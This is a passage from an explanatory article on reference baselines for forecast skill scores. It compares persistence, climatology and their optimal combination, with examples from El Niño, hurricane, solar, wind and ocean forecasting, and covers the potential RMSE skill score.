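Persistence easily beats both Google-based networks and almost ties with the new model on Kling–Gupta efficiency, but it has the worst RMSE of the four. Because persistence repeats real flows, its mean and the size of its swings are automatically right, and its Kling–Gupta efficiency is close to its correlation with the outcome. Murphy's formula for forecasts with full-sized swings then gives a Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 2 × 0.468 − 1, or −0.06, close to the −0.076 in the table. Part of persistence's apparent strength therefore comes from the measure, not from the extra observation.

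Giving persistence an observation that the model lacks can be fair or unfair, depending on the purpose of the test. A flood agency with a gauge on the river can use yesterday's flow, so a model that loses to persistence is of little use to it. On a river without a gauge, nobody could issue a persistence forecast. A study of how well a method uses its inputs should give the model and the baseline the same inputs, or add a version of the model that also receives the past flow.

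### A checklist for reporting a baseline

- State the rule exactly: raw value or anomaly, which hour, and how old the reading is when the forecast goes out.
- Give the climatology's years and averaging window, and confirm that they end before the test period.
- For forecasts a season or more ahead, also report skill against a recent or trend-adjusted normal.
- Say which data set the weights and any statistical corrections, for the baseline and for the model.
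- List any observation that only the model or only the baseline receives.
- Explain how the score combines places and seasons, and report the skill of a local climatology forecast under the same calculation. It should be close to zero.
- Publish the errors of persistence and climatology in their original units, so that readers can recalculate the skill against either.

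## Should the combination replace persistence and climatology as the standard of comparison?

A researcher who publishes the errors of both persistence and climatology still has to choose a reference that marks zero skill. Murphy argued in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* for using the best combination of the two. He thought meteorologists already accepted that the reference should be the most accurate naive method, and the best combination is at least as accurate as either persistence or climatology alone. He expected this change to lower skill scores for many types of operational weather forecast.

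The size of the fall follows from the error formulas for persistence, climatology and the mix. If SS_clim and SS_pers are a model's MSE skill against climatology and persistence, its skill against the best mix is

$$SS_{mix} = 1 - \frac{1 - SS_{clim}}{1 - r^2} = 1 - \frac{2\,(1 - SS_{pers})}{1 + r}$$

The imaginary town's weather model has a skill of 0.55 against climatology and 0.25 against persistence one day ahead, where r is 0.7. Either score, together with r, gives a skill of 0.12 against the mix. A reader who knows r can convert a published score this way without seeing the forecasts, as long as the normal is up to date and the variance is stable.

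The next table applies the formula to three models. The left column gives each model's skill against persistence or climatology, whichever is harder to beat, and the other columns give its skill against the mix.

| Skill against the better baseline | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 | −0.20 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
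| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Using the combination as the reference lowers skill scores most for weak models at moderate values of r, where combining helps most. When r is 0.5, a model needs a skill score of 0.25 against both persistence and climatology to match the combination.

The long neglect of the combination had surprised Murphy, but hurricane forecasters had used it as a baseline since the 1970s. They scored track forecasts against a regression called CLIPER, which Charles Neumann published in 1972, and intensity forecasts against a similar one called SHIFOR, which Brian Jarvinen and Neumann published in 1979.

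### ENSO-CLIPER

Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, extended the combined baseline to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. At the time, researchers usually credited an El Niño model with skill if it beat persistence. In a 1994 assessment, five models explained about 40% of the variance of Pacific temperatures two seasons ahead, compared with about 5% for persistence. That June, nearly all the available models missed an El Niño that was fully developed by the end of the year.

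Knaff and Landsea thought persistence was too easy a test, and gave January 1988 as an example. The eastern Pacific was 0.75 °C warmer than normal that month, down from 2.03 °C above normal in September. A persistence forecast would have kept it at +0.75 °C for the following months, but the ocean soon cooled into a strong La Niña. Any model that forecast cooling, even just a return to normal, would have beaten persistence. A forecaster without a model could have done the same by noticing that the anomaly was already shrinking.

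Their baseline, ENSO-CLIPER, therefore uses the recent trend as well as the latest anomaly. (ENSO is the scientific name for the cycle of El Niño and La Niña.) It forecasts five indices: the sea temperature in four regions of the Pacific, and the difference in air pressure between Tahiti and Darwin. Each forecast is a regression on predictors from a pool of 14:

- the index's own average anomaly over the last one, three or five months
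- the change in that average from the period before, again over one, three or five months
- the three-month average and the three-month change of each of the other four indices.

A computer search tried combinations of these predictors on data from 1950 to 1994. Knaff and Landsea kept a predictor only if it was statistically significant at the 95% level and raised the explained variance by at least 2.5 percentage points. To limit overfitting, they allowed at most one of the three averages and one of the three changes for the index itself. Five indices, twelve starting months and eight lead times of up to about two years made 480 cases. In 69 of them no predictor qualified, so the forecast is climatology.

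Two of the equations for central Pacific forecasts issued on 1 January show how the method changes with lead time. For January to March, the forecast anomaly is 0.065 plus 0.693 times December's anomaly, which is damped persistence with a small constant. For April to June, the equation has no separate term for December's anomaly. The forecast is 0.121, plus 0.492 times the change from November to December, plus 0.864 times the change in the western part of the region between July–September and October–December. If the ocean is warm but steady in December, the forecast for spring is therefore nearly normal temperatures.

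An equation chosen and fitted on 43 years of data will do worse on new years. Knaff and Landsea allowed for this by reducing the explained variance:

$$v_{new} = v_{fit} - \frac{2M(1 - v_{fit})}{N - M}$$

M is the number of predictors in the equation and N is the number of years. A three-predictor equation that explains 50% of the variance in the fitting data should explain about 42.5% in new data. The correction may be too small, because M counts only the predictors kept in the equation and not the other candidates that were tried.

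After this correction, and from the most favourable starting month, ENSO-CLIPER explained up to 64% of the variance in the central Pacific 6–8 months ahead, compared with 50% for persistence. At 9–11 months, ENSO-CLIPER explained 41% and persistence 17%. At 0–2 months, both explained 92%.

### Twelve models and one El Niño

The El Niño of 1997–98 was one of the strongest on record, and the first major one that many groups tried to forecast in real time. *How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting* (Landsea and Knaff, 2000) compared twelve of the groups' models with persistence and ENSO-CLIPER. The study took the forecasts from published bulletins and scored them over seven consecutive three-month periods, from just before the event to just after it.

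The table gives the RMSEs, in °C, of three of the better models in forecasting the central Pacific index. One is the physics-based model of the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP). The other two are statistical. Canonical correlation analysis links patterns in past maps to later temperatures, and the constructed analogue blends past years that resemble the present.

| Forecast | 0–2 months | 3–5 months | 6–8 months | 9–11 months | 12–14 months |
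|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.19 | 1.96 | 2.06 | 2.12 | 1.98 |
| ENSO-CLIPER | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 1.38 | 1.48 |
| NCEP | 0.48 | 0.82 | 1.11 | – | – |
| Canonical correlation analysis | 0.63 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| Constructed analogue | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.30 | 1.35 |

At 6–8 months, the NCEP model's RMSE was 46% lower than that of persistence but 5% higher than that of ENSO-CLIPER. Only two of the twelve models had a larger error than persistence at any lead, and only at leads of less than six months. None of the twelve beat ENSO-CLIPER at any lead up to eight months. An earlier study by Anthony Barnston and colleagues had scored forecasts of the event against persistence and judged that most models did quite well. Landsea and Knaff noted that their results largely agreed with that study's, but that they interpreted them differently.

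Some models beat ENSO-CLIPER on part of the event. At 6–8 months, the NCEP model's error was 31% smaller than ENSO-CLIPER's when the El Niño began, and another statistical model's was 22% smaller when it ended. No model succeeded at both the beginning and the end. At that lead, every method, including ENSO-CLIPER, forecast less than half of the peak warming. Beyond eight months, three models beat ENSO-CLIPER, and canonical correlation analysis was clearly the best of them, but all the errors were above 1 °C.

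Seven forecasts of a single event are too few for a meaningful significance test, as Landsea and Knaff acknowledged. They had also built the baseline that performed best. However, they had derived its equations from data that ended before the event, and forecasts for 1993–96 had given a similar result. There is fairly good evidence that persistence was a poor test of El Niño models in the 1990s, but much weaker evidence about how the models ranked against each other.

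### Solar and wind power

Solar forecasters adopted the mix as a reference more recently. Many papers in the field had scored forecasts in different ways on different data, and Dazhi Yang complained in AIP Publishing's *New Standard of Reference for Assessing Solar Forecast Proposed* (2019) that all of them claimed to be superior, which cannot be true. Yang's study, *Standard of reference in operational day-ahead deterministic solar forecasting* (2019), compared climatology, persistence and their best mix as references, using day-ahead hourly forecasts of sunlight for one year at 32 sites around the world. Yang started from the same rule as Murphy and recommended the mix. A companion note, *Making reference solar forecasts with climatology, persistence, and their optimal convex combination* (2019), derives the relationship between the three and identifies autocorrelation as the main guide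 to choosing among them.

According to AIP Publishing, Yang found the mix best for assessing whether forecasts are reliable, meaning that the average outcome after a given forecast matches the forecast. However, Yang found that a form of persistence that follows the hourly changes in the weather was better for assessing how well forecasts distinguish between different situations. This is plausible because shrinking anomalies corrects forecasts that are too extreme on average, but also makes the forecasts for a clear day and a cloudy day more alike.

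A year later, 33 researchers adopted the idea as a standard for the field. In *Verification of deterministic solar forecasts*, Yang, Alessandrini and colleagues (2020) advised every solar study that issues single-value forecasts to report its RMSE skill against the best mix. They hoped this would allow cautious comparisons between sites and periods. Many researchers still use other references, as the earlier examples from probabilistic solar forecasting show.

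Wind power researchers made a similar proposal twenty years earlier. *Short-Term Wind Power Prediction* (Joensen, 2002) reprints a late-1990s paper by Torben Nielsen, Alfred Joensen and three colleagues, who objected to persistence as the usual reference for forecasts up to 48 hours ahead. They proposed the mix instead, using long-run mean power as the climatology and the autocorrelation at each lead as the weight. They called it almost as simple as persistence, because it needs only past measurements of wind power.

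They tested it on half-hourly output from a wind farm at Hollandsbjerg in Denmark. The autocorrelation was 0.968 from one half-hour to the next, in both summer and winter, and at first fell by a steady fraction at each step. If it kept falling at that rate, the formulas would give these errors, as multiples of the RMSE of always forecasting the mean:

| Lead time | r | Persistence | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
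| 30 minutes | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 hours | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 10.5 hours | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 24 hours | 0.21 | 1.26 | 0.98 |

Errors measured over a year followed the same pattern. The mix was almost identical to persistence for the first three hours, clearly better than both persistence and the mean from then until about a day ahead, and close to the mean beyond that. Nielsen and colleagues advised using the mix at lead times above about three hours, a threshold they based on how quickly large-scale winds change.

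In summer, the autocorrelation did not fall steadily, because the site's daily wind cycle brought similar output every 24 hours. Nielsen and colleagues concluded that forecasters should calculate the weight separately for each site and lead. Madsen, Pinson and colleagues later proposed a common protocol for testing wind power forecasts, with a set of reference models, in *Standardizing the performance evaluation of short-term wind prediction models*.

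### An ocean model that wins and loses

HClimRep-Ocean, the neural network that did worse than damped persistence on sea-surface temperature, did better on other quantities. Nowak and colleagues trained it on 209 simulated years and tested it on 329 forecasts, each starting on a different day of one further year. They compared it mainly with plain persistence. The table converts their errors into RMSE skill.

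| Quantity at or near the surface | 15 days, against persistence | 15 days, against damped persistence | 30 days, against persistence | 30 days, against damped persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.30 | −0.15 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| Salinity | 0.08 | −0.14 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Sea level | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| Currents | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The network has positive scores against persistence in all eight cases, but it clearly beats damped persistence only for currents. At 15 days the network's temperature error was 0.613 °C, compared with 0.532 °C for damped persistence.

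The temperature scores against persistence also rise from 0.30 to 0.50 between 15 and 30 days because the error of persistence grows faster than the network's, which itself rises from 0.613 to 0.697 °C. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the network is especially good at long range.

Comparing the network only with climatology would also have been misleading. At a depth of 450 m, where temperature anomalies last for months, the network beat climatology at every lead time, but its error at 15 days was 65% larger than that of persistence.

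Nowak and colleagues attribute the surface results to the network receiving the state of the atmosphere only at the start of each forecast. After that, winds and heat from the changing weather keep creating new temperature anomalies at the surface. Without information about that weather, the best forecast is roughly a fading copy of the initial anomaly, and a network that adds its own errors at each daily step will do worse. Currents depend more on processes inside the ocean, which the network can learn. The researchers therefore treat damped persistence as the relevant reference for surface temperature and salinity. In their view, a model must beat it to add anything beyond letting the initial anomaly fade.

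Nowak and colleagues tuned this baseline on the test year, but that does not explain the network's temperature results. They tried eight fading times between 3 and 30 days and chose the one with the smallest error in the test forecasts. The best weight at 15 days was about 0.6, and a weight of 0.5 or 0.7 would have raised the RMSE by less than 1%. Damped persistence would be as inaccurate as the network only if the weight were as low as 0.14 or higher than 1. A longer fading time might have improved the baseline further, because the one chosen for temperature and salinity was the longest they tried.

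### Is a fitted mix still naive?

Critics of the combination can object that it is a statistical model, so a forecast that loses to it may still have skill in the ordinary sense. The usual definitions give this objection some support, because fitting a weight takes a little knowledge and some data. EUMeTrain describes the standard forecast as one that usually takes no effort or knowledge to prepare. A guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, calls the reference unskilled and attributes skill to the "smarts" of the forecasting system.

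Climatology, like the combination, has to be estimated from past records. A daily climatology for a town consists of 365 estimated normals and depends on a choice of years and averaging window. Combining it with persistence adds one number for each lead time, estimated from the same records. If climatology counts as naive, it is hard to see why that extra number should disqualify the combination.

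ENSO-CLIPER is harder to defend on these grounds. It chooses among 14 predictors, uses conditions in neighbouring regions and can follow a warm patch as it moves across the Pacific. Landsea and Knaff acknowledged that some readers would see it as more than climatology and persistence, but replied that it only reproduces the average course of past events and is simpler than many statistical models and all physics-based ones. They also argued that, whatever it is called, the field needed a harder test because persistence was much too easy to beat.

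If a baseline can contain fitted coefficients, it is not obvious how many to allow. In hurricane forecasting, the line between baselines and more sophisticated models is already blurred. *TCBench* describes SHIPS, a regression that forecasts intensity from climatology and persistence together with satellite data and the output of physics-based models. SHIPS is built the same way as CLIPER, but it is not a naive forecast. Forecasting centres still use such models because they are accurate, particularly at longer lead times. *TCBench* also notes that AI weather models often forecast intensity less well than simple baselines such as persistence and climatology.

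A limit on a baseline's inputs is clearer than a limit on its complexity. If a baseline could use only past values of the quantity being forecast, the mix of persistence and climatology would qualify, as would a version with one extra past value, but SHIPS and the full ENSO-CLIPER would not. The score would then measure what a model gains from other information. Forecasters could still use a richer baseline under another name.

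Fitted baselines also differ between studies because each research group can choose its own years, method and test data, which weakens the case for the combination as a common standard. Knaff and Landsea dealt with this by publishing a fixed set of equations and the program to run them, so that everyone compared their models with the same forecasts. For solar and wind power, every site needs its own weight, so researchers can fix only the procedure, and a short record leaves the weight uncertain.

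### Useful forecasts with no skill

Another objection is that persistence is valuable information. If a strong El Niño in September makes a warm Pacific in December likely, a forecaster who reports this tells farmers and relief agencies something important. Scoring that forecast as having zero skill seems to imply that it is worthless.

Landsea and Knaff distinguished usefulness from skill. They called an El Niño forecast useful if its RMSE for the central Pacific was below 1 °C, roughly the difference between a moderate event and a strong one, and skilful if it beat ENSO-CLIPER. During the 1997–98 event, ENSO-CLIPER, the NCEP model and several others were useful up to five months ahead, though none of the models was skilful at that range. At longer leads, a few models were skilful but none was useful.

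National weather centres correctly forecast the winter effects of that El Niño about half a year ahead. Landsea and Knaff say this was possible because such events tend to last into the northern winter and peak then. The US Climate Prediction Center's two most successful tools for forecasting seasonal rainfall in the United States were statistical. One used average conditions in past El Niño winters, and the other used a climatology of recent years. The physics-based models contributed little to the success of the forecasts.

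This distinction answers the objection as long as readers don't take "no skill" to mean "worthless". A farmer can't use a skill score to judge whether a forecast is accurate enough to act on. That requires the error in degrees, such as 0.8 °C.

### The forecast a user would otherwise have

Users may also care more about the naive forecast they would otherwise use than about the best possible one. A wind-farm operator who assumes that power output will not change over the next four hours would compare a new model with persistence, and a planner who works from tables of monthly normals would compare it with climatology.

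Suppose the Hollandsbjerg operator is offered a model with an MSE 17% lower than persistence's at four hours. With an r of 0.77 at that lead, the mix would reduce the MSE by 11%, so the model's skill against the mix would be only 0.06. The operator would see the full 17% improvement, but that figure overstates what the model is worth because a spreadsheet could provide about two-thirds of the gain.

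The reply fails when a user cannot combine the two, as on a river without a gauge, where climatology is the proper reference. Some users also need more than the smallest error at each point. Nowak and colleagues point out that damped persistence forecasts every point of the ocean separately, so its temperatures, salinities and currents may be inconsistent with one another. Their network produces consistent maps, which matters to anyone who feeds them into another model, but a score calculated point by point does not measure that consistency.

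### Forecasts tuned for absolute error

The weight w = r minimises squared error, but many forecasters try to minimise absolute error instead. Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, argue that scoring such forecasts by RMSE against the usual combination of persistence and climatology is unfair. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises squared error and the median minimises absolute error, and the two differ when the outcomes are skewed, as they are for solar power.

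Mayer and Yang illustrate the conflict with 32,400 ways of turning weather forecasts into day-ahead forecasts of solar power, each covering a full year at 15-minute steps. No method had both the lowest RMSE and the lowest MAE. They had shown earlier that forecasts with the smallest squared error vary less than the real values, while those with the smallest absolute error come closer to matching the real variation.

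Switching to an MAE skill score would not solve the problem, in their view. The weight in the usual mix minimises squared error, so the forecaster would have to find the weight that minimises absolute error. MAE and RMSE skill scores are also not directly comparable, which defeats the purpose of a common standard. Probability forecasts avoid the choice between mean and median, but they take more work to make, and many users still want a single number.

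Their solution is to calculate the skill that a forecast would have after the best possible straight-line correction for squared error. Such a correction removes any constant bias and sets the size of the swings, so by Murphy's decomposition the corrected forecast has an RMSE of σ√(1 − c²). The best mix, which is persistence after the same correction, has an RMSE of σ√(1 − r²). The potential RMSE skill score is therefore

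$$s = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1 - c^2}{1 - r^2}}$$

Leaving out the square root gives the potential MSE skill score. Both scores are above zero only if c is larger than r, ignoring signs, which means the model's forecast must be more strongly correlated with the outcome than the latest observation is. Persistence has c = r, so it scores zero.

For the town's weather model, c is 0.775 and r is 0.7, so the potential RMSE skill is 0.12. Its actual RMSE skill against the combination is only 0.06 because its forecasts vary too much. Among the solar forecasts, the method with the lowest RMSE had an actual RMSE skill of 36.13%, and the one with the lowest MAE had 33.65%. That gap is large relative to the range of the results, since the worst method scored 27.26%. But the two methods' potential skills were nearly equal, at 36.42% and 36.07%.

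Potential skill ignores the faults that a correction would remove. A forecast that is always 10 °C too warm but otherwise perfect has a potential skill of 1. Because c is squared, a forecast that is consistently wrong in direction can also score well. Mayer and Yang therefore present potential skill as a measure of what a forecast could achieve after correction, and they advise caution when the forecaster is targeting something far from the mean or median, such as a high quantile. The best correction for the test period can also be known only afterwards, so potential skill will tend to be too high in a short test.

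For HClimRep-Ocean's surface temperatures, the score can separate error due to forecasts of the wrong size from error due to missing information. At 15 days, the correlation between forecast and actual anomalies was 0.52, and the damping weight, which approximates r, was 0.60. The formula gives a potential RMSE skill of about −0.07, compared with an actual skill of −0.15 against damped persistence. Rescaling the network's forecasts would therefore remove roughly half of its shortfall, though this estimate is rough because Nowak and colleagues averaged the correlation over the globe. The other half would remain because the network's forecast was less correlated with the actual temperature at 15 days than the starting temperature was.
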